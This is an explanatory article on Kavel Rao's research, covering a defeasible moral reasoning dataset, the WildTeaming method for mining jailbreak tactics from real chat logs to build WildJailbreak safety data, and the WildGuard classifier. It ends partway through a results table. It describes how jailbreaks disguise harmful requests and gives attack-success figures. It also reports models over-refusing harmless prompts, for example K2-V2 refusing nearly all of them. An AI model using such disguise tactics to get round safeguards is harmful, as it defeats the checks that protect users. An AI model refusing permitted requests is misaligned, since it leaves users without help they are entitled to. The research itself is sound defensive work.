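# Kavel Rao's work on WildTeaming, WildGuard and in-the-wild jailbreak data

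## Kavel Rao and the 2023 study of how context changes moral judgments

Kavel Rao is a computer science researcher who has worked on moral reasoning and safety in large language models. The dblp bibliography lists six papers by Rao, all co-authored. Rao is first author of *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), to which Liwei Jiang contributed equally. The same year, Rao and twelve others published *Value Kaleidoscope*, on representing plural and sometimes competing human values in a language model. Two safety papers followed in 2024. Rao is co-second author of *WildTeaming at Scale*, which introduced a method for building safety training data from real users' jailbreaks, and co-first author of the paper on WildGuard, an open model that labels harm and refusal.

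Both the 2023 paper and WildTeaming list Rao's affiliation as the University of Washington, as does *ColorGrid* (2025), by Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, which is about software agents that infer a person's goals. *To Err is AI* (2024), by Sean McGregor, Allyson Ettinger and colleagues, lists it as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. The dblp list of Rao's papers, last updated in December 2025, has nothing newer than early 2025. Rao's views are on public record only in these joint papers.

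A few terms recur in this work. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Distillation means training a model (the student) on text generated by another model (the teacher) or by an earlier version of the student. A classifier is a model that labels text, for example as "harmful" or "harmless".

Companies fine-tune chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, usually by hiding the harmful purpose. A vanilla prompt states its request directly, while an adversarial prompt disguises its request as a jailbreak does, for instance as dialogue in a spy novel, though its intent may be harmless. Over-refusal, which the papers also call exaggerated safety, is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a chatbot will not explain how to kill a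 stalled computer process.

Whether a request is harmful can depend on facts that its wording leaves out. McGregor and colleagues encountered this problem when they judged reports from hackers who had tested an Ai2 model at the DEF CON conference in August 2024. In some cases, a refusal would have been wrong if the user wanted the information for a benign purpose. A year earlier, Rao and Jiang had studied the same dependence on context in everyday morality, though their study did not involve jailbreaks.

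### Defeasible moral reasoning

A judgment is defeasible if further information can strengthen or weaken it. "It's dangerous to set a fire" is a reasonable default, but setting one at a barbecue is fine and setting one for revenge is not. Rao and colleagues turned this into a task in which a language model gets an action and a direction, "more ethical" or "more unethical", and produces a context that moves the action in that direction, plus a reason why it does. For setting a fire and "more unethical", a good output is the context "in a field of dry grass" and the explanation that the fire is likely to burn out of control.

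Rao and colleagues deliberately left out absolute verdicts on whether actions such as setting a fire are right or wrong, partly to make room for different moral perspectives. They also let contexts take any form, so that one context can combine several circumstances. For example, camping makes a fire more acceptable, but camping in a field of dry grass makes it less so. An earlier dataset, NormBank, had sorted contexts into fixed categories such as settings and roles, and another system, ClarifyDelphi, elicited them one clarifying question at a time, but neither supplied reasons.

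The actions come from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues for which crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations. Each rule pairs a judgment ("it's dangerous") with an action ("to set a fire"). The actions are mostly ordinary, such as lending a car or flaking out on a friend. Rao and colleagues excluded acts like genocide that no context could excuse.

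### Building the dataset

The pipeline begins with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model for which OpenAI charged by the request. Rao and colleagues gave it 60,000 actions and asked for two contexts that would make each action more morally acceptable and two that would make it less so, with reasons. It returned 212,000 contexts, many of them poor.

To sort them, the team trained a classifier they call the critic. Three crowdworkers marked whether each of about 20,000 GPT-3 contexts shifted the action in the intended direction, did nothing, or had the opposite effect. The majority vote became the label, with "nothing" and "opposite" merged into "invalid". The critic predicted these labels with 86 percent accuracy on test examples. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because valid contexts outnumbered invalid ones about three to one in the rated data, so a classifier that accepted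 everything would already do fairly well. The test set also included only cases on which all three raters agreed.

Filtering left 85,000 of the 212,000 examples. The critic accounted for only part of that drop, since the comparison student that skipped critic filtering had 143,000 training examples, and the paper's pseudocode applies a second filter, which removes paraphrases, to GPT-3's output as well. The team then fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open 3-billion-parameter model from Google, on the 85,000 examples to produce the first student.

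After this point, training did not use GPT-3. In each round of self-distillation, the student model wrote ten contexts in each direction for actions it had not seen, the two filters removed the bad and repetitive ones, and the student trained on the rest. The first round produced 434,000 training examples and the second 466,000.

The paraphrase filter rests on entailment, the relation that holds between two statements when the truth of the first implies the truth of the second. A ready-made classifier scores each pair of contexts for the same action and direction, once each way. With P(a → b) for the score that context a implies context b, the rule for the i-th candidate is:

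keep(cᵢ) ⇔ for every j < i: not keep(cⱼ), or P(cᵢ → cⱼ) < 0.5, or P(cⱼ → cᵢ) < 0.5

The procedure goes down the list and drops a context only if it and a context already kept imply each other. This removes rewordings but keeps contexts that add detail. "While camping" and "on a camping trip" imply each other, so the later one is dropped. "While camping with small children" implies "while camping", but not the reverse, so both stay.

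Finally, the twice-refined student generated contexts for another 94,000 actions. Rao and colleagues pooled these with the earlier training sets, ran the paraphrase filter, and raised the minimum critic score for a context from 0.8 to 0.96. The resulting dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb (δ stands for "defeasible"), contains 115,000 actions and 578,000 contexts, each context with a reason. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 1.2 million entries because it counts contexts and reasons separately. In one example, the action is letting your mother borrow your car. The strengthening context is that she cannot afford a car and needs to get to a job interview, and the weakening context is that she is driving drunk.

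Crowdworkers checked a sample of 1,000 and accepted 85.9 percent of the contexts and 98.5 percent of the reasons. At that rate, about 80,000 contexts in the full dataset are invalid. Rao and colleagues then trained a final student model on the full dataset.

### What the human ratings show

The team tested each model on actions held out from training. The table gives the share of contexts that the critic passed and three measures from human raters: the share of contexts they accepted as valid, the defeasibility score, and the number of valid contexts with distinct meanings among ten attempts.

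| Model | Training examples | Critic: valid | Humans: valid | Defeasibility | Distinct valid contexts in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (teacher) | – | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 | – |
| First student | 85,000 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 4.78 |
| After round one | 434,000 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 5.05 |
| After round two | 466,000 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 5.21 |
| Final student | 578,000 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 5.69 |

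Defeasibility measures how far the contexts move a judgment. Raters marked each valid context as shifting the action's morality significantly or slightly, and the score is

defeasibility = (significant × 1 + slight × 0.5) / all contexts

Suppose 100 contexts include 40 significant shifts, 32 slight ones and 28 that fail. Validity is 72/100 = 0.72, and defeasibility is (40 + 32/2)/100 = 0.56. A model with 56 significant shifts and 44 failures would have the same defeasibility score but a validity of only 0.56, so the two scores need to be read together.

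On that reading, the figures show more than the paper concludes from them. Validity is the sum of the significant and slight shares, so one can solve for both. About 18 percent of GPT-3's contexts were significant shifts and 38 percent were slight ones. For the final student, a small model, the figures are about 41 and 30 percent. Validity rose from 0.56 to 0.71, while the share of significant shifts more than doubled. The first student's validity was slightly below GPT-3's, the only decline in the table, but about 30 percent of its contexts were significant shifts, compared with GPT-3's 18 percent.

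These ratings are noisy. All three raters agreed on a context's validity in only 57 percent of cases, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the question's subjectivity, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A difference of 0.02 therefore means little, though the 0.15 difference between a 3-billion-parameter model and a teacher almost sixty times its size is less likely to be noise.

To test which parts of the pipeline mattered, Rao and colleagues retrained the student models with one component removed at a time. The clearest effect was on diversity. When they kept only the student's top candidate for each action and direction, instead of ten filtered ones, the number of distinct valid contexts after round two fell from 5.21 to 2.16. The total number of valid contexts hardly changed (6.26 to 6.13), so the model was still about as good at the task but repeated itself more. Keeping one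 candidate also shrank the training set from 466,000 examples to 57,000, which may explain part of the drop in diversity.

Dropping the paraphrase filter had a smaller effect. In round two, distinct valid contexts fell from 5.21 to 4.73, even though the training set was larger without the filter. In round one, they fell by only 0.08. The case for a second round of self-distillation is even weaker. A student that did all its self-training in one round matched the two-round student on human-rated validity (0.62) and defeasibility (0.50), and came close on diversity (5.08 against 5.21). The largest single increase in validity, from 0.62 to 0.71, came with the final dataset and its much stricter critic threshold. This suggests that the quality of the filtering mattered more than the iteration emphasized in the paper's title, though the final step also changed the amount of data.

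The final student's remaining mistakes fall into three groups. Some contexts are trivial, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Others are implausible, such as joining a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes. The rest shift the moral judgment in the wrong direction. For example, when the student had to make offering people money less acceptable, it made the recipient financially vulnerable.

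### The comparison with GPT-4

Rao and colleagues also report that their student model outperformed much larger general-purpose models. On 1,000 test examples, the student scored 0.86 for validity, GPT-4 scored 0.77, and the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT scored 0.71.

Those scores come from the critic alone, and human raters never scored GPT-4's contexts. The same critic had filtered the student's training data at every stage, so the student, unlike GPT-4, had learned to write what the critic accepts.

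In the table above, the critic's score rises from 0.53 for GPT-3 to 0.68 for the first student, while the human rating falls from 0.56 to 0.54. The final student scores 0.86 with the critic and 0.71 with people. Training on the critic's selections explains only part of the gap, since even the student trained without critic filtering scored 0.60 with the critic and 0.51 with people. The critic was trained on ratings of GPT-3's writing and seems to overrate Flan-T5's.

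The ranking of GPT-4 and the student depends on how accurately the critic rates GPT-4's writing, which is unknown. If the critic is about as accurate on GPT-4 as on GPT-3, people would accept close to 80 percent of GPT-4's contexts, compared with 71 percent of the student's. If it overrates GPT-4 as much as it overrates the student, people would accept nearer 62 percent, and the student would rank higher. The team also prompted GPT-4 with instructions chosen for GPT-3 and gave it no examples. The human ratings do support the narrower claim that the student outperformed its teacher.

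### Western bias and later research

A model trained on GPT-3's output is likely to pick up its bias, which earlier studies had found to be Western-centric. Rao and colleagues checked for this by asking the final student model for a context that makes "not having freedom of speech" in a given country less acceptable, changing only the country. For Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the answer was "in a workplace setting". For Thailand, Korea and Russia, it was a country with a history of human rights abuses, and for China, a government using its power to oppress citizens. One action and eight countries are too few to measure the bias, but they show that the filters did not remove it. The critic was unlikely to remove it, because its training labels record only whether a context shifts the judgment in the requested direction.

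Rao and his coauthors conclude that the dataset and models "should never be used as direct moral advice to humans" and are for research only. They note that groups of people disagree about whether some contexts make an action better or worse. They settled such cases in the critic's training data by majority vote among raters, so a minority view counts as an error in that data.

Outside critics have also questioned the source of the actions. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets, including δ-Rules-of-Thumb, and traced most of them to three earlier datasets, one of which is Social Chemistry 101. All three rely mainly on Reddit posts and crowdworkers, so datasets that look independent draw on the same narrow population. Clausen and colleagues also object to using text from language models to evaluate language models,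 at least when the aim is to describe what people think. This objection is strongest if someone treats δ-Rules-of-Thumb as a record of human judgment, because people rated only a small fraction of its contexts and a classifier checked the rest. It applies less to the 2023 study, which used the dataset to train a model that proposes contexts.

Clausen and colleagues describe the dataset without running new tests on it. Two other recent studies of moral context use different data. Freire and Khamassi (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, collected judgments from 101 people on 300 scenarios and grouped the scenarios by how people's verdicts were distributed. Their contexts come from human responses, whereas a model generated those in δ-Rules-of-Thumb and human raters then evaluated them.

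Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether context changes models' moral judgments as much as people's, which the 2023 ratings leave open. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and added details that stressed the good consequences of breaking it, the victim's suffering, or a close relationship to the person affected. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models responded more to consequences than to the other details, while the 132 people in the accompanying survey responded least to consequences and most to relationships.

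A model's agreement with people on the original dilemma was also a poor predictor of whether its judgment shifted as theirs did. GPT-4o-Mini matched the human verdict in 65 percent of the surveyed scenarios and a small open model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, in only 35 percent, yet the open model's shifts followed the human ones more closely when the added detail concerned consequences or suffering. The survey covered just 20 scenarios, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Still, the result matters for interpreting the 2023 validity scores. A rater who accepts a context as valid confirms its direction and, roughly, its strength, but a model can learn to write such contexts without weighing them as people do when it has to choose.

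## WildJailbreak: safety training data based on real users' jailbreaks

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues, including Rao, used a method they called WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a dataset for training models to refuse jailbreaks without also refusing harmless requests. Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with circumstances that seem to excuse it, imitating the contexts in δ-Rules-of-Thumb that change whether an action is acceptable. A model that judges a request by those circumstances will answer it, but a model trained to disregard them may refuse harmless requests too.

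### What came from the chat logs

WildTeaming starts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between chatbots and users who had not been asked to attack them. The team took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the prompt or the reply, and ran the prompts through Tulu2-7B, an open model with light safety training. They kept the 16,854 prompts whose new replies were judged harmful by Llama-Guard, a safety classifier.

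The team read about 200 of them and defined 35 tactics, which are ways of wording or framing a request that help to disguise it. GPT-4 then labelled 105,438 uses of tactics across the whole set, including new tactics that it defined itself. The same tactic often appeared under different names, so the team grouped definitions with similar meanings into 5,688 clusters. The two logs individually gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, so only about 740 seem to occur in both.

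The user prompts contain 6.26 tactics each on average. Samples of 500 prompts from three older safety datasets averaged between 1.77 and 2.07, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older data is not adversarial enough to prepare a model for real jailbreaks. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the user prompts had passed a filter that kept only those that worked against a weakly trained model. DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates written by people, averages 6.57 tactics per prompt, slightly more than the chat logs.

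The cluster totals are even harder to compare, since a larger sample yields more clusters. The older safety datasets yielded 66 to 84 clusters from 500 prompts each, and DAN yielded 510 from only 666. The logs clearly contain many tactics, but these totals do not show that the logs are more varied per prompt than DAN.

When the team used the mined tactics to test existing models, WildTeaming found up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier methods.

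### The four parts of the dataset

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 pairs of a prompt and a response, in four parts.

| Part | Pairs | Response | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | Refusal | Refuse a harmful request stated plainly |
| Vanilla benign | 50,050 | Helpful answer | Answer a request that only sounds dangerous |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Refusal written for the plain version | Refuse a harmful request in disguise |
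| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | Helpful answer | Answer a harmless request that looks like a jailbreak |

The prompts are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote the vanilla ones, which are harmful requests in 13 risk categories and harmless requests that resemble them, such as how to exterminate pests in a house. GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, then produced the adversarial versions using the mined tactics. Only the tactics come from users, as described by GPT-4. The team drew them from the 500 most common clusters and left out the other 5,188. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts do not fully resemble what users write and may carry the style of the models that generated them.

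Filters removed adversarial prompts that had drifted off topic or no longer matched their label as harmful or harmless. The classifier that judged harm agreed with human labels on 90 percent of vanilla prompts but only 81 percent of adversarial ones, so some prompts are probably in the wrong part of the dataset.

GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. For each adversarial harmful prompt, the team reused GPT-3.5's refusal of the plain request behind it, so GPT-3.5 never answered the adversarial prompt. This was a sensible choice because GPT-3.5 was easy to jailbreak. The three versions the team tested gave harmful answers to between 44 and 61 percent of WildJailbreak's adversarial test prompts. But GPT-3.5 could reliably refuse the plain requests, and the model trained on this data learned to give the same refusals to the disguised versions.

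### Training on all four parts, and on some of them

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general instruction-following examples and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four parts. They took the general examples from an existing collection, Tulu2Mix, and removed those containing refusals, including some where the response opened with a refusal but then fulfilled the request.

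The dataset's own test has a harmful and a harmless half, both adversarial. On the harmful half, the team measured the attack success rate, using a classifier to decide whether a response supplied what the prompt asked for. On the harmless half they measured over-refusal, with GPT-4 as the judge. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − attack success rate) + (1 − over-refusal rate)) / 2

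A model that refuses everything scores 50 percent, as does one that answers everything.

Both the harmful and harmless halves of WildJailbreak are necessary. A model trained without the harmless examples answered 0.2 percent of the harmful test prompts, the best result of any training mix, but it also refused 54.4 percent of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore (99.8 + 45.6)/2 = 72.7 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for the model trained on all four parts.

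The table also includes two outside tests of attack success. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests, used here in plain form. The DAN test combines such requests with DAN's templates. All figures are percentages.

| Safety data in the training mix | HarmBench | DAN | WildJailbreak: attack success | WildJailbreak: over-refusal | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 64.1 |
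| Original Tulu2Mix refusals | 20.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 69.0 |
| Older public safety data | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| WildJailbreak, all parts | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 98.4 |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Vanilla parts only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 70.7 |
| Adversarial parts only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 97.4 |

Vanilla training hardly carries over to disguised requests. The vanilla-only model answered 1.9 percent of HarmBench's plain harmful requests but 57.5 percent of the adversarial test prompts. Adversarial training carries over better to plain requests, but only partly, cutting HarmBench attack success from 59.1 to 20.8 percent.

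The harmless examples seem to reduce successful jailbreaks as well as over-refusal. Adding them to the harmful ones lowered attack success on DAN from 36.7 to 14.0 percent. In a pair of models trained only on adversarial prompts, the rate was 44.3 percent without harmless examples and 16.0 percent with them. One possible reason is that a model that sees only harmful prompts in an adversarial style can learn to refuse the style, which does not help when a jailbreak is written differently. When the style appears in both harmful and harmless prompts, the model has to attend to the request itself. The additional data may also account for part of the effect.

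The case for including vanilla benign data is weaker. Jiang and colleagues write that training only on harmful data leads to over-refusal, but the model trained only on vanilla harmful prompts refused just five more of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, a separate over-refusal test, than the model with no safety data (10.4 percent against 8.4 percent). Over-refusal became serious only when the training data included adversarial harmful prompts without harmless counterparts.

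### How far the result extends beyond its own test

The fall from 71.0 to 1.7 percent was measured on a test made by the same method as the training data, with tactics from the same 500 clusters. The underlying requests come from HarmBench and do not overlap with those in training, but the style is the same. The team kept only test prompts that had worked against at least one of several weak models, which makes the test harder, so the 71.0 percent does not estimate how often real users' jailbreaks succeed.

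The harmless half is small, and the WildTeaming paper gives its size as 250 prompts in one place and 210 in another. The published over-refusal rates are all multiples of 0.4 percent, which fits 250, but *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), which uses the released data, counts 210. With 250 prompts, an over-refusal rate of 1.6 percent is four refusals, so small differences in over-refusal rates mean little.

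The improvement on outside tests was smaller but still large. On DAN, attack success fell from 49.7 percent with the original Tulu2Mix to 14.0 percent. With the mix of older public data, which included DAN's own prompts, it fell only to 27.3 percent. On JailbreakTrigger, a set of 400 prompts that use simpler templates, the refusal rate rose from 74.8 to 86.8 percent.

The table covers only HarmBench's standard requests, and the improvement across the full benchmark was smaller. Attack success fell from 24.7 to 9.1 percent overall, but only from 21.3 to 20.0 percent on requests for copyrighted text.

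General ability changed little. The full-mix model scored lower than the model with no safety data on six of nine tests and higher on three. The largest drop on the tests scored in percent was 2.6 points. The grade-school mathematics score fell from 35.0 to 33.0 percent, but it ranged from 29.5 to 33.5 across models trained with different amounts of safety data, with no clear trend.

To find out how much safety data is necessary, the team halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added between 2,000 and 60,000 items from WildJailbreak. The first 2,000 reduced attack success on the adversarial test from 72.5 to 9.5 percent, and the next 58,000 reduced it to 2.3. Over-refusal also fell, from 8.8 percent at 2,000 items to 3.2 at 60,000. The larger amount mattered more on DAN, where attack success was 74.7 percent without safety data, 33.7 with 2,000 items and 14.3 with 60,000. A small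 sample thus teaches a model to recognise WildJailbreak's style, and more data helps it resist other jailbreaks.

These results are from 2024 and come from small models. The team repeated the main experiment on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and got similar results. However, they published only one figure for each data mix and did not report how much it would vary between training runs.

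### Later models and outdated answers

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a later set of open models from Ai2, supports the finding on general ability. The models' safety training data included WildJailbreak, and when the developers removed all the safety data, most other skills stayed about the same.

In *SafeChain*, Fengqing Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. Each model responded safely to between 46 and 67 percent of them. One model, QwQ, responded safely to 97 percent of the harmful requests in StrongReject but to only 64 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts.

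The same team then fine-tuned two small reasoning models on 40,000 WildJailbreak prompts with responses from GPT-3.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses on the WildJailbreak test rose from 49.6 to 96.8 percent, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3 to 14.5 percent. Two other programming scores rose. When the team used the same prompts with responses from a larger reasoning model, including its chain of thought, the LiveCodeBench score was 39.6 percent, but the share of safe responses reached only 61.2 percent.

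The prompts were the same in both runs, so the loss came from the responses. Training on GPT-3.5's short answers seems to make a reasoning model stop reasoning. Jiang and colleagues saw no such loss, perhaps also because they mixed their safety data with a larger amount of general data, which the SafeChain experiment did not do. SafeChain did not measure over-refusal, so the model that scored 96.8 percent could also be refusing many harmless requests.

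*Olmo 3* (2025) gives results on both halves of the test for Ai2's next models and several competitors. Unlike the 2024 measure, this one counts any response to a harmful prompt other than a refusal as a failure, even if the response contains nothing harmful, so the percentages below are not comparable with those in the earlier table. The last column applies the same balanced-accuracy formula.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Balanced accuracy |
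|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 98.0 | 84 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 39.0 | 98.8 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.3 | 99.7 | 56 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.6 | 5.7 | 53 |

K2-V2 has the best score on harmful prompts, but it also refuses nearly everything else in the test. On XSTest, where the harmless questions are plain, it scores an ordinary 87.9 percent. The harmful-only model of 2024 also looked normal on XSTest but failed on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. A developer who tests over-refusal only with plain questions would miss this weakness.

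Olmo 3 7B Think refused only 39 percent of the harmful prompts, even though its training data included WildJailbreak. The dataset's smaller share of the training data may be part of the reason. It supplied 41,100 prompts, about 1.5 percent of those in the sources that *Olmo 3* lists for its reasoning data, compared with 40 percent of the 2024 mix.

Later stages of training can also undo some of the effect. The 2024 experiment ended with fine-tuning, but developers now usually follow it with preference training and reinforcement learning. The share of harmful prompts the Instruct model refused fell from 80.9 percent after fine-tuning to 69.1 percent after the later stages, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 88.1 to 98.0 percent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar decline in safety on two outside tests. On one of them,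 AILuminate, the Instruct model gave unsafe answers to 4.8 percent of prompts after fine-tuning and 9.8 percent at the end. The Think model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak rose from 23.4 to 39.0 percent, so whether refusals rise or fall depends on the later training.

### Repeating the experiment on other models

The 2024 comparisons used one family of pretrained models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined how much that matters. They took 75 small models, pretrained on 25 datasets with three runs per dataset, and safety-trained each one twice on the same data, which included WildJailbreak, with the examples in a different order each time. They then recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

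Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same pretraining data and 0.779 for runs on different data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27 percent of pairs. The pattern remained when other public datasets replaced the safety data.

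A list of the jailbreaks that defeat one model is therefore a poor predictor of which will defeat another, even if both models had identical training data. For WildJailbreak, this favours covering a broad range of tactics over focusing on those that work against a particular model. It is also a reason for caution about small differences between the 2024 mixes, such as 14.0 versus 16.0 percent on DAN. Chang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the variation in overall failure rates to the order of the safety examples alone. The drop from 71.0 to 1.7 percent is far too large to be explained by such variation.

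In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison between harmful-only and mixed training on two Llama 3 models that already had safety training. They sampled 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, drew 64 responses to each, and trained each model on the prompts that most often succeeded, paired with its own safe responses. Attack success on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 11.5 to 2.1 percent, but its refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts rose from 22.4 to 83.8 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 14.3 to 90.0 percent.

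Adding an equal number of harmless adversarial prompts helped only partly. The larger model still refused 49.0 percent of the harmless test prompts, and the success rate of attacks against it rose back to 5.1 percent. The 2024 mix had kept over-refusal at 1.6 percent, but it included 50,000 harmless adversarial prompts and 300,000 general examples. Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 harmless prompts and no general data. Their experiment confirms that training only on harmful prompts risks over-refusal, and suggests that a one-to-one ratio is not enough to prevent it when the dataset is small.

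It also shows that WildJailbreak has become dated. Of the 5,000 harmful prompts, 2,607 never succeeded against the larger model in 64 attempts, so more than half were no longer useful for training it.

Liwei Jiang, first author of the WildTeaming paper, has since worked on an alternative to fixed datasets. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that a defender trained on known attacks is always behind the newest ones. In their method, one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from each exchange. Some rounds start from a harmless request, and the defender loses if it refuses, so it cannot win by refusing everything. The benign half of WildJailbreak serves the same purpose.

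Models trained this way were more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than models trained against static attack data, and attack success on models that already had safety training fell by up to 95 percent. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They concede that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the automated scorer that judges whether responses are safe, for which they suggest classifiers such as WildGuard.

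## WildGuard: an open model that labels harm and refusal

WildGuard is a moderation model, a classifier that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *WildGuard*, along with WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train and test it. The model gives each exchange three yes-or-no labels: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Companies can use these labels to block harmful exchanges, and researchers can use them to score other models, since measures of attack success and over-refusal depend on identifying refusals.

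Refusal needs its own label because a response can be harmless and still fail the user. Suppose someone asks how to kill a Python process. One chatbot explains the command, while another refuses because it cannot give instructions for violence. Neither response is harmful, so a classifier that labels only harm gives the same label to the useful answer and the over-refusal.

Most earlier open moderation models labelled only harm. To detect refusals with them, researchers could count every harmless response as a refusal, which works fairly well if all the prompts are harmful but badly otherwise. They could also search responses for stock phrases. The list that Han and colleagues compiled for comparison includes "I'm sorry," and "September 2021", a knowledge cut-off date that older chatbots often mentioned.

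### Format and training data

WildGuard takes a fixed instruction followed by the user's prompt and the chatbot's response, and outputs three short lines, one per label. In the example in Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, a user asks how to rob a bank and the chatbot replies that it cannot respond. WildGuard labels the request harmful and the response both a refusal and harmless. If there is no response, WildGuard labels only the prompt and gives "N/A" for the other two labels.

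Han and colleagues fine-tuned WildGuard from Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in about five hours on four GPUs. The results hardly changed when they tried five other base models, which suggests that the training data matters more than the base model.

That data, WildGuardTrain, contains 86,759 items. Together with a test set, WildGuardTest, it makes up WildGuardMix.

| Source | Items | Share | Contents |
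|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic adversarial | 40,356 | 47% | Prompts disguised using WildTeaming, some with responses |
| Synthetic vanilla | 31,523 | 36% | Plain prompts from GPT-4, some with responses |
| Synthetic complex responses | 3,501 | 4% | Replies from GPT-4 that are hard to classify, and related prompts |
| Annotator-written | 9,491 | 11% | Prompts from Anthropic's public datasets |
| Real users | 1,888 | 2% | Prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat |

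For the vanilla harmful prompts, the team listed specific topics within 13 risk categories and had GPT-4 write requests about each topic. The vanilla benign prompts include requests that only look dangerous, such as one for Captain Ahab's social security number.

The team chose 17,821 of the synthetic prompts, harmful and harmless, and paired each with both a refusal and a compliant answer. They generated these responses with mostly open models, adding a sentence to each prompt that told the model to comply or refuse. The pairing prevents a classifier from learning to guess the refusal label from the prompt alone. It could do so with ordinary chat data, where harmful prompts tend to get refusals and harmless ones tend to get answers.

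An early version of the classifier mislabeled some responses, mostly answers with warnings or caveats. So the team had GPT-4 write more of these, along with other difficult cases, such as a reply that completes most of a list of tasks but refuses one.

GPT-4 also labelled the synthetic pairs, and the team moved responses that did not match their intended category. To check the labels, they collected human judgments on 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92 percent of labels for prompt harm, 95 percent for refusal and 82 percent for response harm. The 18 percent disagreement on response harm is substantial, and WildGuard learned from those labels, although Han and colleagues take the results as confirmation that the labels are high quality.

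### How far people agree about harm

WildGuardTest has 1,725 prompt-response pairs from the same synthetic pipeline. Three people labelled each pair for all three tasks, and the majority vote became the correct answer. The team dropped a label when no two raters agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. The figure of about 5,000 test items in the paper's abstract counts each label separately.

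Han and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm.

Combining these values with the share of positive labels in the test gives a rough estimate of how often a second rater would agree with a positive label. If one rater called a response a refusal, another would have agreed about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for harmful prompts and only about 58 percent for harmful responses. The raters had passed a screening task that required at least 80 percent agreement with the researchers, so members of the public would probably agree with each other even less often.

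The definition of harm in WildGuardTest is therefore partly the team's own, as they acknowledge. The final labels may also be biased towards GPT-4's, because after the vote the team ran GPT-4 on the test set and rechecked the items where it disagreed with the human label. This could have helped both GPT-4 and WildGuard, which was trained on GPT-4's labels, in comparisons with other models.

### Results against GPT-4

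The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 of 200 prompts are harmful, and a classifier flags 40 prompts, 36 of them correctly. Precision is 36/40 = 0.90, recall is 36/50 = 0.72, and F1 is 0.80, or 80 on the scale used here. A classifier that flagged nothing would label 75 percent of the prompts correctly, but its F1 would be 0.

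| WildGuardTest (F1) | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best earlier open model |
|---|---|---|---|
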